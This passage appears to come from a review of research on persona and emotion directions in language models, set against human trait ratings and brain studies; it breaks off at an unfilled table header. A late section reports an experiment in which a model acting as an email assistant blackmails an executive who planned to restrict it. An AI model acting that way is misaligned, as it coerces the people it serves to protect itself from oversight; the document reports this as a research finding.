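The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two random directions in 5,000 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.03 or below -0.03, so this is a strong relation. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and only half of the axis's squared length (0.71² ≈ 0.5) lies along the first component, so the two are not interchangeable.

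The relation also fails in at least one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to Llama 3.3 70B. Its default character was not at one end of the first component, and that component did not clearly pick out roles like the Assistant. For this reason, Lu and colleagues recommend finding the axis by subtraction. However, subtraction gives an axis in any model, because the default character always differs somewhat from the average role. Evidence that characters vary mainly along the Assistant Axis therefore has to come from the PCA, not from the existence of the axis.

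### What steering changed

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically took on these roles while still identifying themselves as AI. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience, and in the role of an economist it said it was born in São Paulo.

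Steering made all three models adopt other identities more often, but the kinds of identity differed. Qwen mostly presented itself as human, Gemma more often as nonhuman, and Llama was evenly split between the two, so the far end of the axis is not a particular character. Steering seems to weaken the default identity, while the instruction and the model's own tendencies determine what replaces it. At the strongest settings, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose. This style could be what ghosts, bards and prophets have in common, or it could be a side effect of pushing activations outside their normal range. Steering equally hard in random directions would help to distinguish these explanations.

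The researchers also steered base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They took the axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then steered the base versions along it as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often mentioned being friendly, kind or helpful. So the direction already had a related meaning before assistant training, and that training probably built on it.

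The components of base Gemma also closely match those of the trained model, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. The researchers recorded the base model's activations while it read the trained model's answers, rather than while it wrote its own. The two versions therefore distinguish the same texts in nearly the same way, but the characters in the base model's own writing might vary in other ways.

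Lu and colleagues report an even closer match for individual role vectors, with cosines above 0.99. These high cosines are weaker evidence of similarity if the vectors still contain a large part common to all roles. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, even though their second entries, the only ones that differ, are opposites. PCA removes the common part first, so the principal components are the better comparison.

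### Different roles, different components

A smaller sample of roles gives almost the same Assistant Axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from 30 roles and 50 questions drawn at random from the original lists. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. But a random sample has roughly the same mix of roles as the full list, so this doesn't show whether a different mix would give a similar axis.

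The results of PCA depend heavily on which characters are included. Suppose characters differ independently in how theatrical they are and in how many people they represent. A list of bards, ghosts and accountants might have a standard deviation of 3 in theatricality and 1 in the number of people represented. The variances are then 9 and 1, so theatricality is the first component and accounts for 90 percent of the total variance. A list of parents, mayors and presidents could easily reverse the two standard deviations, and therefore the order of the components, even though the model is the same.

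Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a very similar result in *The Granularity Axis*. They used the same 240 questions but chose 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and international figures such as the president of the World Bank. Their first component ran from individuals to institutions and explained 52.6 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 42.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Its cosine with the difference between high-level and low-level roles was 0.97 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama. That difference had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. The default character lay near the middle level in Qwen and near the fourth level in Llama, not at the edge.

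The direction Qin and colleagues found may already appear in Lu's map of Qwen and Llama, where the second component also separated collective characters from individual ones. Lu's collective characters included swarms and hives, while Qin's included central banks. If these are the same direction, the model has a stable set of directions, and the choice of roles determines which one comes first. Both groups studied Qwen3-32B, so the two directions can be compared directly.

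Lu and colleagues accept that their list of roles is probably incomplete, but argue that the small number of components suggests they have captured important ones. This argument is weak, because a narrow list of roles would also need few components. The choice of mental states limits the brain-imaging results in the same way.

### Averages and compressible activations

Low dimensionality also depends on averaging. Suppose differences between roles contribute a variance of 10, and differences in wording and content between answers by the same role contribute 1,000. The role then accounts for 10/1,010, or about 1 percent, of the variance in single answers. Averaging 1,000 independent answers per role reduces the variance from wording and content to 1,000/1,000 = 1, so the role accounts for 10/11, or 91 percent, of the variance in the averages.

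A persona space is thus a map of averages, so it can be simple even if character has only a small influence on any given sentence. Averaging celebrities' brain patterns across volunteers had a similar effect. Averaging makes sense for studying a model's typical behaviour in a role, but it is less suitable for studying how the same character differs from one situation to another.

Activations may also compress well regardless of the task. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models simple word tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities. The tasks involved no characters and the researchers did not average over answers, yet 30 components explained 40 to 90 percent of the variance in activation vectors with around 5,000 entries.

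This makes it less remarkable that 8 components explain 70 percent of the variance among roles in Qwen, though that is still far fewer than the roughly 270 of 463 components PCA would need to explain as much of the variance in pure noise. The comparison with word tasks is also loose, because Lee and Vijayan's prompts all had the same short format, which limits how much the activations can vary. A better control would group a model's answers by something other than character, such as topic, and average them in the same way. If 275 topics needed as few components as 275 roles, the low dimensionality would not be specific to characters.

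### Character or writing style?

A bard and a consultant also write differently, so the Assistant Axis might partly separate literary prose from practical advice. Some of Lu's results suggest this. In long simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis. Technical questions and requests for practical instructions kept replies near the Assistant end. Requests for a particular literary voice, emotional disclosures, and questions about what the model experiences moved replies away from it.

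Yoo and colleagues examined which words the axis makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 of 31 languages, the best match for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. *Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests that the difference between the Assistant and a role-played persona may rely at least partly on the same mechanisms as the difference between the Assistant and a story. It uses a contrast of this kind as a measuring scale but does not treat it as the only correct Assistant direction.

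Style is probably not the whole explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports four directions each for persona, style and topic in unrelated domains, including code and sports. The overlap between two such sets is 1 if they span the same space and about 0.0008 if they are random. Persona directions from different domains overlapped by 0.51, but the shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.18. The 0.18 overlap is far above chance, so persona and style are related, but most of the persona space lies outside the style space.

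Qin and colleagues ran a more direct test by having the model process exactly the same text after each role instruction, so that differences in wording could not affect the result. The roles still fell in nearly the right order from individual to institution, with rank correlations of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama. In a related test that also controlled for emotion and formality, however, the level of the role explained only 4 and 15 percent of the otherwise unexplained variance during the shared text, compared with 94 and 74 percent at the end of the role instruction. The role therefore has a reliable but weak effect when the words are the same. Repeating this test with Lu's roles would show how much of the Assistant Axis remains when the text is identical.

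### How many directions does a persona need?

Other methods give very different counts. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) studied six personas in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They use "persona" loosely, to include an assistant that is frustrated, one that uses emoji, and one that writes only in capitals. For each persona, they trained a classifier to detect from the activations whether the persona's instruction was present. They then removed the direction the classifier used, trained another on the remaining activations, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than chance.

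Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, recorded about 2,000 personas in three models of similar size and argue that the personas lie on a curved surface. If so, the persona space would have fewer intrinsic dimensions than the number of components PCA needs to describe it. A circle, for example, has one intrinsic dimension, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, but PCA needs two components to describe it.

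Qin and colleagues used the participation ratio, which estimates how many components effectively share the variance. It is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | components for 70% of the variance among roles | 4–19 |
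| Qin and colleagues | participation ratio for 75 social roles | 3.4–8.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | intrinsic dimensions of about 2,000 personas | 15–23 |
| Xu and colleagues | components for 99% of the variance | 200–500 |
| Malik and ElSherief | directions that reveal a single persona | 18–36 |

These numbers are compatible because the participation ratio largely ignores small components, while Malik and ElSherief's method counts every direction that reveals the instruction, however little it affects the text. If one component has half the variance and 5,000 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is still only 4. For the emoji persona in Llama, the average number of emoji per answer rose from 9.5 with one direction to 13.5 with all 22, so the later directions added comparatively little.

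Malik and ElSherief also ran a PCA on the averages for their six personas, which they had chosen to include two of each of three kinds: constraints on behaviour, cultural identity and style. The leading components matched these three kinds, in that order, with no sign of an Assistant Axis. This result mostly reflects the choice of personas, and a PCA on six points can give at most five components. The problem is the same as with Lu's roles but more severe, so the result is not independent evidence for other axes.

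There is better evidence that the space is curved, but accounting for the curvature improves predictions only modestly. Xu and colleagues tested whether distances between activations could predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance gave the correct answer 62.1 percent of the time, and distance along the curved surface did so 68.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. These should have been easy cases, because the less similar persona differed at least three times as much in behaviour. Even with the better measure, then, position in persona space only roughly predicts what a character will do.

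Malik and ElSherief's results also suggest that straight directions don't capture all of the information about personas in Llama. After they removed every direction that a linear classifier could use, a nonlinear classifier still detected the personas with 73 to 79 percent accuracy.

### Other languages and larger models

Most of this work used English. When Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 30 other languages, its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the gap. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, and correcting for the noise in both languages raises the Swahili figure only to 0.41 (0.378/√(0.969 × 0.886)). Poor translation might explain more, because a language model translated the instructions and nobody checked the translations. Agreement was generally higher for languages with more text on the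 web. Chinese was an exception at 0.62, although Qwen comes from a Chinese company. The contrast between the default character and other roles therefore seems only partly shared across languages.

Larger models seem to spread the differences between characters over more components. Qin and colleagues found that the participation ratio rose from 3.4 in Qwen3-8B to 4.4 in Qwen3-32B, and from 5.0 in Llama-3.1-8B to 8.6 in Llama-3.1-70B. The first component still ran from individuals to institutions, but its share of the variance fell to 46 percent in the larger Qwen and 31 percent in the larger Llama. Model family also seems to matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had a higher ratio than Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. Both size and family may explain why Lu's study counted as many as 19 components for Llama.

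Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, recorded 1,000 personas in a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and found that later training can change the number of effective dimensions. After they trained the model on computer code with security flaws, which also makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations, the participation ratio at the last layer fell by 10.5 percent. Similar training on secure code produced a fall about a third as large. Across all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by an average of only about half a percentage point, so the effect may be confined to the final layers. Each kind of training was run only once.

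Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the personas vary along but did not identify what those directions mean. The largest model used to test the Assistant Axis in these studies is Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues note that they tested no frontier models and no models that reason step by step before answering, as many current models do.

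## Do language models organise traits and emotions as people do?

People rate one another on traits all the time, whereas a map of roles such as oracles and hives has no obvious counterpart in human judgments. Geng and colleagues compared how 385 traits relate to one another in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The human data are ratings, not brain scans, so the comparison can show whether the model organises traits as people's judgments do, but not whether it organises them as their brains do.

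### Two tables of relations

The ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers place characters on scales with two named ends, such as cowardly to brave. The 2023 release of the data contains 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. Geng and colleagues dropped scales about matters such as age, hair colour and occupation, and scales on which few characters came near either end. For each remaining scale, they averaged each character's ratings, typically from about 26 people, to get a list of 2,000 averages. The correlation between two lists shows whether characters who score high on one scale also tend to score high on the other. A table of these correlations for every pair of scales shows which traits people think go together.

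To build the model's table, the researchers adapted the persona-vector method. For each end of a scale, they picked the five characters whom people had rated as most extreme. They told Qwen to be each character, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and asked what it would do in ten scenarios. Three answers per scenario gave 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 answers for each end, and a judge model kept only those that clearly showed the trait. The researchers then subtracted the average activations at one end from those at the other to get the scale's direction. Each cell of the table gives the correlation between two scales' directions.

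The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between the matching cells of two such tables, with each pair of scales counted once. It works on the same principle as RSA. With three scales there are three pairs:

| Pair of scales | Human ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| kind–cruel and warm–cold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| kind–cruel and clever–stupid | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| warm–cold and clever–stupid | 0.1 | 0.2 |

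The Mantel correlation is 0.95 for these invented numbers and 0.77 for the real tables, which have 73,920 pairs. Chance can't explain the 0.77, because shuffling the scales in the model's table gave correlations close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

Noise in the human ratings hardly limits the score either. When Geng and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' tables correlated at 0.998. The model's table correlated at 0.77 with the human one, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the variance. The rest must come from real differences between people and the model, or from noise in the model's directions. These directions are fairly noisy, since two directions for the same trait correlated at only about 0.6 when they came from different pairs of characters.

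### Synonyms and character names

Any system that places "kind" near "friendly" will match part of the human table, even if it captures little else about people. To check for this, the researchers linked every two scales with a human correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, then ignored all pairs within the same chain of links. The Mantel correlation fell only to 0.71. This control probably removed many pairs that weren't synonyms, because it excluded 15,297 pairs. That is possible only if at least one chain contained more than 80 scales, and so many scales can hardly all be synonyms.

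The character names are a more serious problem, because they carry human ratings into the model's side of the comparison. Suppose people rated many of the same characters as both the kindest and the most honest. The directions for kindness and honesty then come partly from the same role-plays, and they will be alike even if the model represents the two traits quite differently. The researchers compared three kinds of instruction on the 220 scales for which all three worked:

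| Instruction names | Mantel correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| the trait only | 0.635 | 40% |
| the character only | 0.707 | 50% |
| the character and the trait | 0.775 | 60% |

Removing the names cuts the explained variance by a third, but the leak may not account for all of that loss. When the instruction gave only a trait, Qwen often failed to act out the trait's harmful end. It gave too few usable answers on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, a problem that disappeared when the instruction also named a character. These scales are not among the 220, but weak role-play may have affected other directions too. The figure of 0.635, which is still high, is the safer estimate of what the model has learned about traits without help from the raters.

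The match also varies between traits. The scale from empath to psychopath relates to the other scales in almost the same way for people and the model (0.92), but the scale from activist to nonpartisan does not (−0.14). Geng and colleagues attribute most of the poor matches to scales that mean little for most characters, such as Coke to Pepsi.

### Competence and warmth

In a PCA of the 385 directions, the first component explained 37 percent of the variance and the second explained 22 percent. No other component reached 10 percent. The scales with the most weight on the first component include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, precise–vague and deep–shallow. Those with the most weight on the second include warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable. Geng and colleagues identify these components with the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg's team found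 in 1968, and so with competence and warmth.

The resemblance is striking because the researchers built each direction separately and did not tell the model which traits belong together. But neither label fits perfectly. The first component also includes factual–exaggerating and the size of a character's vocabulary, so it may partly reflect a careful way of speaking. The second includes sunny–gloomy, which is closer to valence than to good intentions. The researchers matched the components to the older axes by looking at the scales with the largest weights. A PCA of human ratings on the same 385 scales would allow a numerical comparison.

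Two components also leave 41 percent of the variance unexplained, and it takes 21 to explain 90 percent. It is unclear how well the human and model tables agree on this finer structure. Some scales begin with their favourable end (wholesome–salacious) and others with their unfavourable end (bitter–sweet). A model that encoded only which end people prefer would get the sign right for many pairs, which could produce a sizeable Mantel correlation. Removing the first component from every direction lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.61, so the match does not depend on that component alone. However, the second component also runs from good to bad, so removing both would better test whether the model has learned anything subtler.

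### Reading characters from their lines

If the directions represent traits in general, they should also work on text unlike the answers that produced them. Geng and colleagues collected lines of dialogue from Wikiquote for 256 characters who were not in the role-plays. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations and correlated the average with each trait direction. They then compared the resulting predicted profile with the human ratings.

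Over all 385 scales, the median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95 percent of characters. On the 195 scales that had matched best in the earlier comparison, the median was 0.40. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* had an especially high correlation, at 0.77. The lines contain almost no trait words, so the method can't have worked by finding words like "ruthless" in the text.

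Part of this success may come from what most characters have in common. If audiences rate most characters as more brave than cowardly, and most film dialogue produces activations that also lean towards brave, nearly every predicted profile will correlate with nearly every real one. The shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because it shuffled the traits, not the characters. Subtracting each profile's average correlation with the other 255 characters would help, as it did in the test of summed mental states.

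The method fails on some characters because it picks up how they talk, whereas viewers also know what they do. Little John's blunt lines in *Robin Hood* suggested someone cold and selfish, but people rate him as a warm companion, so his correlation was −0.51. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious, but audiences see him as a spontaneous goof-off.

All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of late 2026. The study also didn't steer the model along these directions, so it doesn't show that the model uses them when it writes about people. Geng and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

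### A model's impression of its user

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested whether an unknown user's warmth and competence can be read from a model's activations while it processes the user's message. Each of three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first wrote about 275,000 short messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "vicious" and "lethargic". Deas and McKeown then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the activations whether the imaginary user was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. They also asked the models directly to judge these traits.

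| | Asked "what is your impression of me?" | Asked about the author of a text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 48–52% | 62–81% | 80–90% |
| Competence | 52–57% | 60–65% | 75–85% |

Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. When the question came from the user, the models called almost everyone warm and competent. The activations therefore contain information about the user that is missing from the models' answers. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

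Models' direct ratings are unreliable for text about other people too. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, asked several models to rate how social media posts portray politicians and social groups. When given no examples, GPT-4o matched the human annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale for 43 percent of posts when rating trust and 34 percent when rating competence. The annotators also agreed with each other less about competence, so the lower figure is not entirely due to the model.

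Deas and McKeown then applied their probes to 2,000 real messages to chatbots. All three models gave more hedged answers to users whom the probes scored as less competent, though those users' messages may have differed in other ways that invite hedging. The probes also gave lower competence scores to African American Language than to mainstream English. This gap remained when the researchers compared parallel versions of the same texts, so the probes are at least partly detecting a stereotype about how someone writes. The study does not show that warmth and competence are a model's leading dimensions for representing users, because the probes were trained to detect only those two.

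### Does valence lead among emotions?

Emotions are a closer match for the brain research on mental states. The largest study is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. In a PCA of the resulting vectors, the first component explained 26 percent of the variance and the second 15 percent. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the first component correlated with people's ratings of valence and the second with their ratings of arousal.

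van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis with two small open models, and *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applied a similar one to models that process both images and text.

| Models | Emotions | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
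| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | up to 0.83 | up to 0.21 or 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 171 | up to 0.76 | up to 0.17 or 0.45 |
| vision-language models | 6 | 0.90 (median) | much less consistent |

Valence is clearly the main dimension, and arousal is only sometimes the second. The two figures for arousal in the small models depend on which model wrote the stories. Gemma's stories gave the higher value in both cases, perhaps because they varied more in intensity. The figures for the small models are also the best from 30 or 40 layers, which inflates them. A high correlation is also easier to get with six emotions than with 45.

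The leading component can change from layer to layer. With one set of stories, Gemma's first component tracked valence well in layer 16 but hardly at all by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence was still there, and it had presumably moved to other components. Arousal also seems to be spread across components. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), a weighted combination of several components fitted arousal ratings of 27 emotions with a correlation of 0.87, and valence ratings with 0.97. Those ratings came from the model itself, so the result is stronger evidence that its activations match its own answers than that they match people's ratings. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also found both dimensions in English and Chinese, but it used emotion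 labels to shape its map of the emotions.

Brain scans suggest a slightly different order. In the 2016 study behind the 3d Mind Model, valence had the smallest effect of the three dimensions. The difference may arise because that study's 60 states vary more in rationality than a list of emotions does. Testing a language model on all 60 states would be a fairer comparison.

The research on emotions includes a causal test, which the trait study lacks. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities start with equal scores, raising one by 212 points means Claude would choose it about 77 percent of the time.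 The directions for single emotions therefore affect what the model prefers, but this doesn't show that the model relies on a general valence axis.

### Why the leading axis differs between traits and roles

The leading axis among roles is how similar each role is to the assistant, while the leading axis among Geng's traits resembles competence. These results don't conflict, because the methods keep and discard different information.

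What researchers subtract from the activations has the most effect on which dimensions they find. Suppose activations record only how far an answer departs from the usual assistant manner and how warm it is. A kind character might score (5, 3) and a cruel one (5, −3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 6), so the departure from the assistant cancels because both characters share it. Lu and colleagues subtracted only the overall mean. For a bard at (5, 1) and a consultant at (0, 1), that leaves (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), so only the difference in departure from the assistant remains.

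Averaging also plays a part, because each end of a trait scale combines answers by several characters, which largely removes whatever is peculiar to any one of them, such as Petyr Baelish. A role vector averages over questions and instructions but keeps everything typical of that role, including its vocabulary and setting.

As with roles, which of the remaining differences comes first depends on the choice of items. If 30 scales concern intellect and 20 concern warmth, and their directions are equally long and otherwise unrelated, intellect will account for 60 percent of the variance. Doubling a direction's length also quadruples its contribution. Being precise or vague changes the wording of an entire answer, which could make the directions for these traits long. The order of the two components is therefore weak evidence that competence matters more than warmth in how the model organises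 traits.

The Assistant Axis and Geng's first component, competence, may also overlap. Developers want an assistant to be knowledgeable, precise and diligent, and these traits are at one end of Geng's component. The first component in Lu's own map of traits seems very similar. Measuring the angle between the Assistant Axis and the competence component in a single model would show how much they differ.

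### Social life, or how people write about it?

The match between people and models has two main explanations. One is that both have learned how social life works. If kind people tend to be honest, anyone who meets enough people will notice, and a model trained on enough accounts of them will learn the same pattern. The other is that the model has learned how people write about one another. "Kind" and "honest" appear in the same descriptions, and the model would learn this even if kind people were no more honest than others.

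Geng and colleagues argue that the structure is latent in language and that any capable learner would extract it, which is compatible with both explanations. Their human data can't distinguish between the two explanations either, because the people being rated are fictional. If screenwriters tend to make villains clever and cold, this convention will shape both the audience's ratings and the text a model learns from.

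The best evidence for the second explanation comes from much simpler systems. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors from fastText and two similar programs, which reflect only which words tend to occur together. Averaging a story's word vectors ignores word order and involves no reasoning about the character. Yet the averages identified the story's emotion from 12 options in 41 to 51 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for guessing, even though the writers had been told never to name the emotion. Stories about the same emotion share other words, and for this reason Sofroniew and colleagues describe the valence and arousal axes as unsurprising.

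Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models do nothing more. On some of the other tests, the models did considerably better than the word vectors. Averages of words can't explain the effects of steering or another of Sofroniew's results. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in late layers for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The two messages differ by a single digit, so the model must have combined the number with its knowledge of the drug.

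These studies include no comparable result for traits. The match between the two trait tables, the two components and even the predictions from dialogue could all arise from associations between words. The next step is to build the same 385 directions from static word vectors and see how close their match with the human table comes to 0.635. If they match it equally well, we can infer little from the trait results about the model's understanding of people. If they fall far short, the model has learned more than which words go together.

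The evidence so far slightly favours the second explanation, mainly because it assumes less. The lower competence scores for African American Language also support it, since dialect doesn't indicate a person's ability but much writing treats it as if it does. The two explanations could both be true, because people write about real life, and human raters may also learn which traits go together partly from stories and gossip. A better test would use real acquaintances and traits for which observed behaviour differs from the usual descriptions, then check whether the model follows the behaviour or the descriptions.

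### Comparisons with brain activity

A few studies have compared language models with brain activity related to people, but none has directly compared trait directions in a model with the brain's person space. The GPT-2 comparison used definitions of traits, not particular people. *Family lexicon* (Bruera and Poesio, 2024) came closest to a comparison for particular people. Thirty-three Italian volunteers named eight people and eight places that mattered to them and answered questions about each, including personality, appearance and shared memories. The researchers used a language model to turn the answers into one vector per person or place. They then recorded EEG while the volunteers read these names, along with those of eight famous people and eight famous places, and pictured each one.

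They predicted the response to each name as a weighted sum of the responses to other names, giving more weight to names with more similar vectors. The predictions were better than chance from about 250 to 800 milliseconds after the name appeared, and were best for people the volunteers knew personally. So a model's vectors carry some information about how a brain responds to a friend's name. However, the items also included places, so a prediction could do fairly well just by resembling the typical response to a person. The vectors also mix personality with jobs, looks and anecdotes, so the result doesn't show that traits were responsible. *Exploring the Representations of Individual Entities in the Brain* had earlier reported a similar link for people and places, also using EEG.

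In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features of a small language model's activations to predict eight people's fMRI responses to 200 spoken sentences. They found a group of voxels that responded to sentences about people. This finding distinguishes people from other topics but does not distinguish kind people from cruel ones.

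For emotions, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked two models to pick the odd one out among sets of three videos, millions of times, and built a 30-dimensional map from each model's choices. The map from the model that could see the videos matched the brain activity of five viewers better than maps based on human ratings did, including in the temporoparietal junction. Its dimensions corresponded mostly to categories such as fear and amusement, some blended with broader qualities. But the map came from the model's choices, not its activations, and the viewers were watching emotional scenes, which is different from thinking about someone else's state of mind.

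No published study appears to have tested a language model's trait directions against brain scans of people thinking about particular individuals. The materials for such a test exist. Researchers could run the biographies of the 60 celebrities in Thornton and Mitchell's study through a model and score each celebrity on the directions for warmth and competence. They could then check whether these scores predict participants' brain patterns for each celebrity as well as human ratings do.

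## Is representing a person the same as playing a character?

A volunteer whose brain is representing Bill Nye still answers questions as themselves. By contrast, researchers record persona vectors while the language model is speaking as the character, and steering with these vectors changes how the model behaves. For example, Qwen took on a human name and career when Lu and colleagues steered it away from its default character.

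A direction for warmth could have three functions in a model:

- It represents someone else if activity along it rises when the user seems warm.
- It represents the speaker if activity rises whenever the person speaking at that point in the text is warm.
- It produces conduct if raising the activity makes the model's next words or actions warmer.

A single direction can have several of these functions, but each kind of evidence bears on only some of them.

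| Evidence | Function it can show |
|---|---|
| brain patterns while a volunteer thinks about a friend or celebrity | representing someone else |
| brain patterns while a volunteer judges their own traits | representing oneself |
| a model's activations while it reads a user's message | representing someone else |
| a model's activations while it answers in character | representing the speaker or producing conduct |
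| steering while a model writes | producing conduct |

Activations recorded during role-play are ambiguous because a model that has just written a rude sentence also processes that sentence while writing the next one. Averaging the activations over an answer therefore mixes the effects of rudeness already in the text with whatever causes the model to write more of it.

The scanning studies of person space are correlational. None of them changed a volunteer's brain activity along a warmth dimension. If researchers could do that, the volunteer would most likely see a friend as warmer, and perhaps treat the friend differently, but would not necessarily become a warmer person.

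### What steering shows about conduct

Steering can change what a model does as well as how it talks. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play simple economic games. In one, the model received $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering.

The model's words and choices did not always change together. In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. The strongest steering tripled the altruism score that a judge model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only 50%. Steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving in several games. A direction may therefore reproduce how a character talks better than how the character acts.

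A direction can also change a model's behavior without representing the trait it is named after. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, all of which mainly made the model act more independently. With the deference vector, the share of tool uses in which the model asked the user something fell from 78 to 16 percent. Conversely, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found directions that detected the Big Five traits well but were less effective for steering.

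To show that a model normally relies on a direction, researchers have to block the usual activity along it and see whether the behaviour disappears. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which pushes the model's activity back whenever it moves too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Capping made harmful or bizarre answers less common without reducing the model's abilities. This is good evidence that movement along the axis contributes to such answers in ordinary conversations. The brain studies have no equivalent test for warmth or competence.

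### Do models use the same directions for themselves and others?

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They extracted vectors for both speakers' emotions from the human's turns, and again from the assistant's turns. The vector for a given emotion in the current speaker was nearly the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the other party's emotion were almost at right angles to these.

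The 171 emotions nevertheless had much the same arrangement in both sets of directions. RSA could not rule out that the brain's representations of the self and other people are related in this way, with the same layout on different axes. However, Claude seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, whoever they are, rather than itself from everyone else. The vectors hardly changed when the researchers renamed the human and the assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2".

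The emotion vectors from third-person stories about invented people were closer to the current speaker's vectors than to the other speaker's. Claude therefore uses similar directions when it writes about a desperate character and when it speaks as one. These directions also affect the assistant's behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that the executive about to restrict it was having an affair. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail the executive, and steering with "calm" made it less likely.

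The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase, so writing about desperate people need not leave Claude desperate. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker was hiding it. It worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but its strongest responses to ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.

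Training on stories may have more lasting effects. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a model trained on stories takes on the characters' traits when it acts as the assistant. In one set of stories, some characters give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In another, only the narration reveals that some characters enjoy activities such as working on spreadsheets. The paper concludes that assistants take on traits from human characters they resemble, so learning to represent such a character can change how the model plays its own default character.

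Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction that might look reserved for the model itself. They extracted a pain direction from 25 open models and measured activity along it in 420 short conversations, just before the model replied. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average conversation.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear |
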